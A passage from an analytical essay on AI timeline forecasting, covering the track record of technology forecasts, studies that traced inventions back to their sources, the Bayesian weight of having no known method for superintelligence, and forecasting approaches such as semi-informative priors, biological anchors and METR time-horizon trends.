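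The average mark was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also offer two more lenient measures. By one, 66 of the 81 forecasts (81%) were at least half true. By the other, 72 (89%) identified research that had advanced and was still being funded, though some of the systems had not been finished. Their 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, restates the result as "76% or better", depending on the definition of accuracy.

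The evaluators made the test harder by scoring the forecasts in 2018, two years early, and by removing the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research goes well" became a flat prediction. But a forecast needed only a single working system anywhere in the world to count as correct, which is a low bar, and some of the forecasts were modest. One was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, when artillery had been firing laser-guided shells since the 1980s. The forecasters also disagreed with one another. One predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another said that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one. The average therefore describes only the group as a whole, and a reader in 1999 would still have had to decide which forecasters to believe.

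Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about guns, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Albright had similarly found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. He suggested that long forecasts about computers were possible because the trends towards cheaper and more capable machines were already visible in 1967.

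That seems encouraging for AI forecasters, who also have long trends to extend. But Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts were about wider use of things that existed in 1967. Businesses already had computers, and satellites already relayed television, whereas superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

### Whether, when and by what method

A forecaster may predict whether a technology will arrive, when it will arrive and how it will work. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another, and the scoring rules don't all test the same ones.

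Fye and colleagues tested whether forecasts got the date right, allowing an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. A prediction made in 2000 for 2020 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14% of longer ones did. Kott and Perconti, who were testing forecasts for 2020, would have given full marks if a predicted system had first worked in 2002. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, that system would have arrived too early for the forecast to pass. The 14% doesn't contradict Kott and Perconti's 76%, because the two studies scored different forecasts by different rules.

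The forecasting project TechCast reports better results for dates. Its forecasts of when a technology would reach 30% adoption, made ten years ahead, were off by an average of about one to three years. But such an average can leave out the worst failures, because the error cannot be calculated for a technology that has not arrived.

Muehlhauser's general impression, in *Futurism's Track Record*, is that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become feasible. He thinks futurists judge this far better, as long as they respect known physics, but often expect things too soon. They are also poor at predicting social consequences and which workable inventions people will want to buy. He formed this view by reading many old predictions and histories of invention, and he says a systematic survey would be better.

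The results of Fye and colleagues partly support him, since they show that dates are hard to predict, but not that the errors are mostly in one direction. His claim about feasibility is harder to test. A technology that arrives was clearly feasible, but one that hasn't arrived may still be, so a forecaster who calls something feasible is never proved wrong. For example, no one has shown that humans can't hibernate, and bears, which are also large mammals, do it for months. Kahn and Wiener may yet be right that human hibernation is feasible, but the example of bears didn't help them predict the date, since two of their four worst-rated forecasts were about hibernation by 2000.

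When a forecast hasn't yet been proved right or wrong, Muehlhauser looks at whether expert opinion is moving towards it. The few people who thought in the 1950s that AGI was feasible do well on this test, because many more experts came to agree with them. This is reasonable evidence, but it can't settle an argument with sceptics who say the experts are mistaken.

Methods are even harder to predict. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon predicted that people who were serious about protecting their data would back it up online, on computers in other cities, and many now do. He reasoned that hard disks had grown so large that a backup would take thousands of floppy disks. But larger removable disks were already on sale, and people moved to online backup mainly because it was convenient. Luu gave futurists credit in such cases, but noted that a strict reader would mark the prediction wrong because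 the stated cause was wrong.

Forecasters can sometimes predict a technology without knowing how it will be built. The physicist Gerard O'Neill argued that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone invented the internal combustion engine, because steam would also have worked. He thought it would have been unreasonable to expect anyone to predict radio, which depended on a discovery in basic physics. On this view, a capability is easier to predict if there are several ways to achieve it. That would strengthen the case for expecting superintelligence if more than one of the pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe could work. But O'Neill's own record is a reason to be cautious about dates, since he expected many colonies in space by about 2010, with more under construction every year.

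None of these scores counts what forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and of the field, because a military that fails to foresee a weapon may suffer as much as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. A reader of Muehlhauser's post makes the same complaint about futurism in general, listing home computers, the web and antibiotics among the inventions it failed to predict. Another reader replies that Murray Leinster described networked home computers in a 1946 story. A third points out that magazines printed so much science fiction that one could find a story to match almost any invention.

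This omission matters for the no-route argument because a scored list can show how often technologies arrive after someone has described them, but not how often they arrive when nobody has. The scorers also don't record whether each forecaster could describe a method at the time. To learn about inventions that depended on ideas nobody had thought of yet, one can start with the finished invention and work backwards.

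### Tracing inventions back to their sources

The U.S. Department of Defense expanded Project Hindsight in 1965 to find out which kinds of research had proved useful. Teams of specialists compared 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a night-vision scope, with the equipment they had replaced. For each new feature, the teams looked for the "event" behind it, meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 710 events. The teams classed 91% as research in technology and 9% as science. Scientists' results on assigned problems took a median of nine years to reach a system. Results from undirected science, which aims to extend general knowledge, could take 20 years or more.

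A much-improved weapon typically combined 100 to 200 small advances, none of which accounted for much of the improvement. Engineers made many of these advances after development had begun, including 41% of those for the Lance missile and 60% of those for the Minuteman II. Development of the Lance, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft began after someone had given an assurance that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the advances show that some of it did not. The designers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience, but they or their colleagues found what was missing and the systems entered service. So engineers can start with an incomplete method, believe that it is complete and still succeed.

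The teams also found that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people their field did not recognise as experts. In the cases they sampled, other researchers knew about the work but disagreed about its merit, and the person doing it had to move elsewhere and find new funding. Someone who asked the leading experts which approach would succeed could have missed these contributions.

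Early results from Hindsight alarmed supporters of undirected science. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that science in the United States, commissioned its own study from a research institute in Illinois. The resulting report, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), traced five innovations as far back as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them). Its history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through work on telephones, ceramics and magnetism in several countries, and ends with computer memories in the early 1950s.

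About 70% of the events in TRACES were undirected research, which peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

| Years before the innovation | Undirected research completed | Research aimed at an application completed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Ten years before one of these innovations, a well-read observer could have found most of the relevant science in print. But more than a third of the applied research had not yet been done, and the observer would have had to pick out the relevant papers from thousands of others. The percentages are also based on counts of events, regardless of their importance, so the last 15% of the undirected research could include the discovery that made the rest useful.

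Critics made the same complaint about Hindsight. Kreilkamp, a philosopher at the National Science Foundation, objected that it gave the transistor, which transformed electronics, the same weight as a minor improvement to a component. Others objected that the teams looked back only about 20 years, so the study's design excluded most of the undirected science. The report's author accepted that the systems' uses of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations would far outnumber the recent events. But events grew rarer towards the start of the period, so extending it somewhat might not have added many.

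TRACES had weaknesses too. Each team classified its own events, using less detailed rules than Hindsight's, and stopped when the innovation first appeared, which left out later engineering. The choice of cases probably influenced both results most. The Department of Defense studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon, which naturally rely on engineering, while the National Science Foundation studied new products, several of them close to laboratory research. Each study found that the kind of research its sponsor already favoured was the most important. If superintelligence comes from improving present models, its development may resemble that of Hindsight's weapons, with many small advances and short delays. If it needs a new paradigm, the cases in TRACES are the better comparison, and part of the science may already be decades old.

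Both studies looked only at successes. The Hindsight report admits this and warns that the conditions it found behind successful projects do not guarantee success. The problem is worse for forecasting. Suppose 100 scientific findings looked ripe for use in 1940 and 10 of them led to a product by 1970. Researchers who traced those 10 products back would find that the science behind each one existed by 1940. But someone in 1940 who predicted that each finding would lead to a product within 30 years would have been wrong about 90 of the 100.

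To estimate the real proportion, researchers would have to list the promising findings of some past year and follow all of them forward, including those that led nowhere. Neither Hindsight nor TRACES did this. Douglas says the main ingredients of the transformer were in print by 2015, and the missing ideas for superintelligence may be in print already. But the tracing studies can't show how likely that is, or how long it would take someone to combine those ideas.

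## How much a missing method should change a forecast

A few years before some inventions arrived, nobody could describe how to make them, and other inventions still haven't arrived after centuries. So the lack of a method can't settle when something will arrive, but it can make an early date less likely. How much less likely depends on two proportions that people in this debate rarely state.

Let *A* be the claim that a capability arrives within ten years, and let *E* be the fact that nobody has publicly described a method for it. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the effect of *E* on the chance of *A*:

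$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid\text{not }A)}$$

The upright bar means "given". *P(A)*/*P*(not *A*) is the starting odds of arrival, before considering *E*, so a 50% probability is odds of 1 to 1 and a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Its top is the share with no described method at the start among capabilities that arrive within ten years, and its bottom is the same share among capabilities that don't. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

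### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose there are 200 capabilities, of which 100 will arrive within ten years and 100 will not, so the starting odds are even. Suppose also that 30 of the arrivals and 90 of the non-arrivals lack a described method today. The likelihood ratio is 30/90, or a third. Of the 120 capabilities without a method, 30 will arrive within ten years, so learning that a capability has no method lowers its chance of arriving in that time from 50% to 25%.

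If 70 of the arrivals lack a method instead of 30, 70 of the 160 capabilities without a method will arrive, and the chance falls only to about 44%.

*E* counts against *A* in both cases, as it does whenever *E* is less likely if *A* is true than if *A* is false. Yudkowsky gave the general principle in an essay on Read the Sequences, writing that in probability theory "absence of evidence is always evidence of absence". This holds because the starting probability has to be an average of what you would believe with the evidence and what you would believe without it. Using the figures of 30 and 90, a described method would raise the chance from 50% to 87.5%, so the lack of one must lower it. Anyone who would take a published engineering plan as a sign that superintelligence was close must therefore take the absence of a plan as at least a slight sign that it isn't.

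The principle also applies to sceptics. A commenter under *Seek fair expectations of others' models*, a reply to Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay, objects to people who forecast a later date for AGI when AI disappoints them but don't forecast an earlier one when it impresses them. Someone who reasons like this can only become more sceptical.

A missing method lowers the chance of arrival within a decade from 50% to 5% only if the likelihood ratio is 1/19. If 90% of the capabilities that don't arrive within a decade lack a published method at the start of that decade, then fewer than 5% of those that do arrive can lack one.

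The starting odds matter at least as much. In the two examples, someone who starts at 10% ends at about 4% or 8%, and someone who starts at 80% ends at about 57% or 76%. So two people who agree completely about *E* could still make very different forecasts.

Evidence can also be very convincing when it appears even if its absence matters little. The LessWrong post *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* compares a bus that doesn't come with a suspect who doesn't confess. A long wait without a bus is a good reason to think the line isn't running. A confession is strong evidence of guilt, but plenty of guilty people never confess, so the lack of one is only weak evidence of innocence. Likewise, a published plan for superintelligence could be very strong evidence even if its absence is weak evidence. If such a plan proved that superintelligence would arrive within ten years,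 but only 30% of such arrivals were preceded by one, the absence of a plan would lower a 50% chance of arrival only to 41%.

### What the historical record can supply

Histories of successful inventions, such as TRACES, help to estimate how many of them lacked a method beforehand, but they reveal little about inventions that never arrived. NCSES, the American government's centre for science and engineering statistics, notes that much research examines what makes new products succeed. Its own working paper covers failures, but only of products that reached the market after 2000. Their makers had found a way to build them, even if few people wanted them, so the paper leaves out projects that ended because nobody could make the product work.

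Forecasters need a list of capabilities that people wanted, written before anyone knew which would arrive. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of modern chemistry, wrote one in the 1660s. The Royal Society's *Robert Boyle’s astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010) describes the list's 24 items and says people have since achieved several, including flight, underwater exploration, lighter armour, and drugs for pain and sleep. The list itself, which the Royal Society (2010) also published, includes the cure of wounds at a distance and "a perpetuall light", neither of which people have achieved.

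Hardly anything on Boyle's list arrived within ten years, and he had no method for most of it. That supports the assumption in both examples that a large majority of things that don't arrive in time lack a method. But too few items on the list arrived within ten years to compare them with the ones that didn't.

Following one item over a longer period gives a rough comparison. Nobody had a complete, workable method for powered flight at the start of any of the 24 decades between 1663 and 1903, and flight arrived only in the last. Since *E* held every time, the likelihood ratio was exactly 1, and the lack of a method could not have helped anyone pick out the right decade. Someone who gave flight a 4% chance in each decade would have done well, but only by knowing how rarely such things arrive. This is a single case, chosen because flight did arrive.

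Mathematics has better lists of problems. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, including unsolved ones, and found that about half were still open after 100 years. At a steady rate, an open conjecture has about a 7% chance of being resolved each decade. AI Impacts warns of several biases. One is probably that the list leaves out many conjectures that were proved within a month, since those seldom become famous. The data were last updated in 2020, before AI began solving such problems. The 7% figure is also only a starting probability. To get a likelihood ratio, someone would also have to record which conjectures had a promising line of attack and when.

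METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks at how fast people and AI have solved problems on existing lists, such as David Hilbert's and Ben Green's. METR calls this metric crude, but the problems it counts were at least chosen in advance, unlike those in announcements of AI successes. The mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results up to early 2026 as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AI has since solved far harder problems, but companies still choose which attempts to report.

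So there is rough historical evidence that a high share of the technologies that didn't arrive lacked a method, but the evidence doesn't establish how many of those that did arrive also lacked one. Estimating that second share for AI requires reasoning about what would make it high or low.

### What counts as a method

The likelihood ratio depends on how complete a description people ask for. The figures in this table are invented, and every row starts from a prior probability of 50%.

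| What nobody has | Share of arrivals lacking it ten years before | Share of non-arrivals lacking it | Chance falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good reason to think it possible | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| A search procedure | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| An engineering plan | 70% | 90% | 44% |
| A tested recipe | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Other people would choose other figures, but the last row holds by definition, because nobody can have a tested recipe for something that doesn't exist yet. Even things that are about to arrive tend to lack the fuller descriptions, so the fuller the description, the less its absence means. The engineering-plan row varies most between fields. Rockets usually have a plan before they fly, so a missing plan would be stronger evidence against a rocket arriving soon than against a better language model arriving soon.

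AI developers already have a search procedure, but they lack an engineering plan and a tested recipe for superintelligence. Newport's complaint is true of the plan and the recipe, but these are the descriptions whose absence should change a forecast least, unless he can show that the search procedure has no real chance of success.

The principle of total evidence requires people to use the most informative description of what they have observed. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, a biologist who has dug up fossils, none of them intermediate between two species, should reason from the fossils she found and not merely from the fact that she found no intermediate ones. The two descriptions can support different conclusions. Similarly, "nobody has described a method" leaves out much of what people know about AI, such as the measured growth in effective compute and the share of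 research that AI already does. It would be better to ask how often capabilities arrive within ten years when all of these facts hold, though there are very few past cases to compare.

### How long development takes

Brooks thinks new technologies take decades to become practical. If he is right about AI, the lack of a method is very strong evidence against short timelines, because the main idea behind anything that will be practical within ten years must already exist.

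A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a capability needs one missing idea and then *d* years of development, where *d* is at most ten. Suppose also that arrivals are spread evenly over the ten years. A capability that arrives in year 8 with *d* = 5 gets its idea in year 3, so it has no method today. One that arrives in year 4 must have its idea already. The share of arrivals that lack their idea today is

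$$P(E\mid A)=1-\frac{d}{10}$$

Suppose that superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with every date in that period equally likely. Suppose also that if it isn't going to arrive by then, there is a 90% chance that nobody knows how to build it today. Learning that nobody knows how then lowers the 50% to 47% if development takes two years once the method is known, 36% if it takes five and 18% if it takes eight. If development takes ten years, the chance falls to zero.

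Recent AI ideas have reached users quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, which it is built on, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model only four months after OpenAI released its first. These are favourable cases, since both ideas ran on hardware and software that companies already had. An idea that needed new kinds of chip, or robots to gather its data, could take much longer.

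When developers produce abilities through training, without a theory of how those abilities work, they lack an explanation about as often for the abilities that arrive as for those that don't.

### How hard people have looked

If nobody has looked for a method, nobody will have one, whether the capability is near or far. The lack of a method is stronger evidence that the capability is far off when thousands of capable people have searched for years, as they have for AGI, because they would probably have found an easy method. But a large effort also makes arrival more likely, so a forecaster who lowers the odds of AGI because the search has failed should also set higher starting odds because of the size of the effort.

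Searches can miss methods that already exist. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years before, and their status changed only because somebody rediscovered or checked the solution. If published solutions to precisely stated problems can go unnoticed, so can a useful published idea about machine learning that nobody has labelled as a solution.

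A failed search can also become outdated quickly when the searchers improve. In August 2026 a commenter on Understanding AI wrote that, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, the company had tried and failed to solve other problems, including Millennium Prize problems. By the end of November, AI had settled one of those, the Riemann hypothesis.

### Secrecy, and Constantin's reply to Yudkowsky

*E* concerns only what is public. Suppose developers keep half of all methods secret, whether or not the methods lead anywhere. In the example with 30% and 90%, the shares without a public method rise to 65% and 95%. A forecast that starts at 50% then falls to 41% instead of 25%.

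Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay relies heavily on the possibility of hidden progress. Sarah Constantin, who worked on AI applications and thought AGI was probably further off than Yudkowsky did, replied that the argument "doesn't seem probabilistic enough". She agreed that a secret laboratory might already have strong AI, but seeing no evidence of one is weak evidence that there isn't one. Secret research could always technically be far ahead of public research, and someone who gives that possibility too much weight can be talked into almost anything.

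When Constantin read new papers from the top conferences, she was surprised by how little AI could do about as often as by how much. She wouldn't have expected that pattern if hidden research were far ahead, unless the people hiding it were more strategic than she thought people usually are.

She and Yudkowsky agree on the principle but disagree about the size of the likelihood ratio. Her check worked better in 2017, when leading laboratories published much more of their work. But METR's October assessment of Anthropic gives her some support. Including the company's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration only slightly, so hidden work was ahead of public work, but not far ahead.

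Constantin thought AGI would need new theoretical breakthroughs and said she couldn't predict how long they would take. She was confident only in rejecting the narrow claim that strong AI would arrive in five to ten years using just the concepts already published in 2017. Nobody has built AGI since, so she hasn't been proved wrong. But the transformer was one of those concepts, and developers have got much further with it than her low opinion of AI's ability to generalise would have suggested.

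For AI in 2026, secrecy, fast development and the ability to train systems without explaining how they work all raise the share of cases in which superintelligent AI would arrive without a public engineering plan. The intense search for a method lowers that share. On balance, 70% seems more realistic than 30%, although someone who shares Brooks's view of development should choose a much lower figure.

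### Counting the same ignorance twice

Updating on *E* gives the wrong answer if the starting odds already take *E* into account. Most people who estimate when AGI will arrive know that nobody has published a plan for building it. A forecaster who starts from their average probability and then lowers it because there is no plan has counted the same fact twice. With a likelihood ratio of 1/3, counting *E* once lowers a probability of 50% to 25%, and counting it twice lowers it to 10%.

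Rewording the complaint has the same effect. Critics say that there is no theory of intelligence, no specific plan, and that key ideas are missing. These claims overlap a great deal, since a field that lacked a key idea would usually lack a complete plan too. Someone who treated them as three independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of a third, would lower a 50% forecast to below 4% because of what may be little more than one observation.

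A commenter under *The basic argument for AI safety*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this problem. The post argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. The commenter replies that any single decade, out of all possible decades, has a chance far below 1%, and that there is little or no evidence to justify a higher figure. The commenter doesn't lower the figure a second time. But the chance for a random decade is a poor starting point for one in which companies are spending enormous sums on building superintelligence. And if the figure seemed reasonable partly because nobody knows how to build superintelligence, the lack of evidence can't also count as a separate reason for it.

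The probability of AGI arriving in a given period can be low even without *E*. One of Constantin's readers spread 95% of the probability of AGI almost evenly over the next century and left 5% for later. That gives about 5% to any five-year period in the century, including the one from five to ten years ahead, and requires no view about methods.

### Arguments from ignorance

Philosophers since John Locke have called it an "argument from ignorance" to infer that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Textbooks list this as a fallacy, and the no-route argument looks like an example. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, argue that some arguments of this kind are good. "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" is reasonable if researchers have run proper trials, whereas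 "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is hopeless.

They differ partly in the sensitivity of the test, meaning its chance of detecting something that is there. A good trial would probably reveal a toxic drug, but people have little faith in tests for ghosts. People also doubt that ghosts exist to begin with. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) argues that the ghost argument is weak because of these features of its content, and that other arguments with the same logical structure can be perfectly convincing. For the no-route argument, the test is a search for a published method. Its sensitivity is 70% in the example where 30% of arrivals lack a method, and 30% in the example where 70% lack one.

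Hahn and her colleagues also tested how ordinary people judge such arguments. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and asked how convinced a listener should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments for a claim averaged 4.53 and arguments against it 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much larger difference, with arguments from reliable sources averaging 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. That seems right for AI too, where "nobody knows how to do this" is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who has seen the leading companies' unpublished work.

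A second experiment concerned how complete a source is. If a railway timetable doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, the train almost certainly doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. If a newspaper archive doesn't mention a secret treaty, that is much weaker evidence that no treaty exists. Published AI research is more like the archive, because it leaves out commercial secrets.

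Optimists also argue from ignorance when they say that superintelligence must be near because nobody has shown that it is far away. This is closer to the argument about ghosts. Nobody has a reliable way to show that an invention is more than ten years off, so we would expect no such demonstration whether superintelligence is near or far. Each side often accuses the other of shifting the burden of proof, but Hahn and colleagues point out that this only labels an argument as weak, without explaining why the missing evidence is a poor reason for the conclusion.

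### Lack of imagination and the Wright brothers

A weaker version of the no-route argument is "I can't imagine how anyone would do this, so nobody will do it soon." It relies only on what one person can think of, usually with today's tools in mind. Yudkowsky complained in 2017 that researchers who called AGI distant seemed to be estimating how long they would need with their current methods. After asking around on Twitter, he guessed that one computer science graduate could by then do in a week almost anything the entire field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

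People who expect superintelligence soon can make the same mistake about obstacles. If they can't think of anything that would stop it, the reason may be the limits of their own imagination. The physicists who expected fusion power within twenty years hadn't yet discovered most of the instabilities that would delay it.

Expert dismissal is evidence against an idea, even though experts sometimes dismiss ideas that later work. Some people reply that the Wright brothers were laughed at too, to which the astronomer Carl Sagan answered that people also laughed at Bozo the Clown. Suppose, again with invented figures, that experts dismiss 60% of the ideas that later work and 95% of those that don't. An idea that started with even odds would then have a 39% chance of working after experts dismissed it. Examples of experts being wrong don't turn their dismissal into evidence in the idea's favour.

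## How forecasters handle methods nobody has described

A forecaster using Bayes' rule needs starting odds that don't depend on knowing a method. Forecasters have four main ways to estimate when a capability will arrive without saying how anyone will achieve it. They can count the years of failed attempts, estimate how much computing power would be enough, extend a trend in performance, or model what happens as AI takes over AI research.

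### A chance every year

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die every January, and superintelligence arrives the first time it lands on 20. The hazard rate is 5% a year and the average wait is 20 years. After thirty years without a 20, the average wait is still another 20 years, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Someone who knows these odds should give the same forecast every year, including the year before superintelligence arrives.

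If an invention has the same 1-in-20 chance of arriving each year, Yudkowsky is right that it looks as distant two years beforehand as fifty years beforehand. An expert could then say "about twenty years" for decades without making a mistake. That forecast isn't very reassuring, because it implies a 40% chance that the invention arrives within ten years. But most projects show some progress along the way, as the Wrights' gliders did, and the yearly chance should then rise.

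Nobody knows how many sides the die for AGI has. Each failed roll is then some evidence that it has a lot of them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this kind of problem. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely to begin with. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a chance of 1/72 for the next year, and for the next ten years

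$$1-\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=1-\frac{71}{81}\approx 12\%$$

In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Because the rule was far too optimistic at the start, it is still too optimistic after 70 years without success.

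Davidson, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, replaced Laplace's fixed assumptions with four choices: when serious attempts began, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. If the first trial had a 1/*N* chance of success, then with his preferred setting for the last choice, the next trial after *n* failures has a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies had taken and settled on an *N* between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central figure. Updated to 2026, the central figure gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years. The chance is 5.6% if *N* is 100 and 0.9% if it is 1,000.

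In Davidson's central estimate, 70 years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370, so the failures are weak evidence that AGI is far off. Davidson concludes that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, before the field existed, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power are growing fast. If a trial is instead a given percentage increase in total research or computing, many more trials fit into the next decade. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he defined trials by calendar years, 8% by research and 15% by computing. He combined these, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8%, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

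A commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the framework, objects that the framework is useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. That seems too harsh, because the framework at least shows which assumptions a low forecast needs. Its worst limitation, which Davidson chose deliberately, is that it ignores all evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the AI of the day was nowhere near AGI. By November 2026 the evidence he had left out pointed the other way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was closer to fully automating AI research than he had thought, and was approaching it faster. The 8% is best read as what someone could have concluded in 2021 without looking at any AI systems.

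### Enough computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, she assumed that once developers could afford enough computing, somebody would find a way to train such AI with it.

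Cotra's anchors were estimates of computation based on biology. If a brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person has used about 10²⁴ operations by the age of about 30, which is a billion seconds. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all nervous systems over evolution had performed about 10⁴¹. Her other anchors, based on training neural networks of roughly brain-like size, mostly fell in between. She weighted the anchors, projected how fast computing would get cheaper and algorithms better, and got a median date of around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

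In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky called the approach a trick that never works. He argued that the amount of computing AGI needs depends on the method, and that the brain's consumption reflects the brain's method, which engineers won't be using. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar forecast in 1988. He thought matching a brain would take about 10¹³ operations a second, and that a supercomputer would manage this by 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, and no human-level AI followed.

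Cotra's defenders saw the anchors as limits on the answer rather than precise estimates. If copying evolution by brute force would work with 10⁴¹ operations, a cleverer method should need fewer. But crossing the range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ would take 17 years even if effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues project. Developers passed the bottom of the range in 2022 without getting AGI, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

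The forecast also depended heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two or three years. At one halving every two and a half years, it would fall about fivefold in six years. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues use, it would fall 729-fold in the same period. An Astral Codex Ten discussion of the report's failings is headed "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project." One commenter there used to suspect that forecasters chose early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI, but now thinks the bias ran towards late dates.

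The approach requires a good estimate of how efficient the method will be, though not a description of the method itself. Some later forecasters have kept the idea of a threshold but tried to estimate it by measuring AI instead of brains.

### Extending a curve

Forecasters most often extend the curve of METR's time horizon. METR measures how long human experts take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the horizon's historical doubling time at about 210 days, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

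Cotra used this trend in January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. Within a year, that would grow to 17 hours if it doubled every 210 days, or 33 if it doubled every 135 days. She guessed 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says her forecast already looked much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks left to measure the model well.

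To get a date for superintelligence, a forecaster must decide what horizon is long enough. Going from five hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 8.6 doublings, or about five years at the slower pace and just over three at the faster one. But a model that could do year-long software projects might still be bad at running a hospital. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds even to AI that could replace a company's programmers, and if so, which one. They also note that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings should keep getting faster.

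Performance on tests can also differ greatly from performance at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's own data on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's, and the gap was growing. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam compared real work with estimates rather than METR's measurements. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt had found a gap of only two or three times between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work inside AI companies. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the horizon on tasks that are easy and cheap to check at about 20 times METR's figure, though he had expected four times. Because the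 horizon varies this much with the kind of task, there may be no single horizon to extrapolate.

The choice of trend can change the forecast date by centuries. Ege Erdil, a forecaster who used to work at Epoch AI, told Patel in 2025 that nobody can literally extrapolate a trend to full automation. AI had automated only a tiny share of the economy, and extending that trend, as Hanson likes to do, would suggest that full automation is centuries away, which Erdil doesn't believe.

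### Modelling AI that does AI research

A trend continues only if somebody keeps finding improvements, so the fourth approach tries to estimate how productive the people and AIs looking for them will be. The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) in April 2025, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. They chose that year because they considered it the single most likely one, though their median dates were somewhat later.

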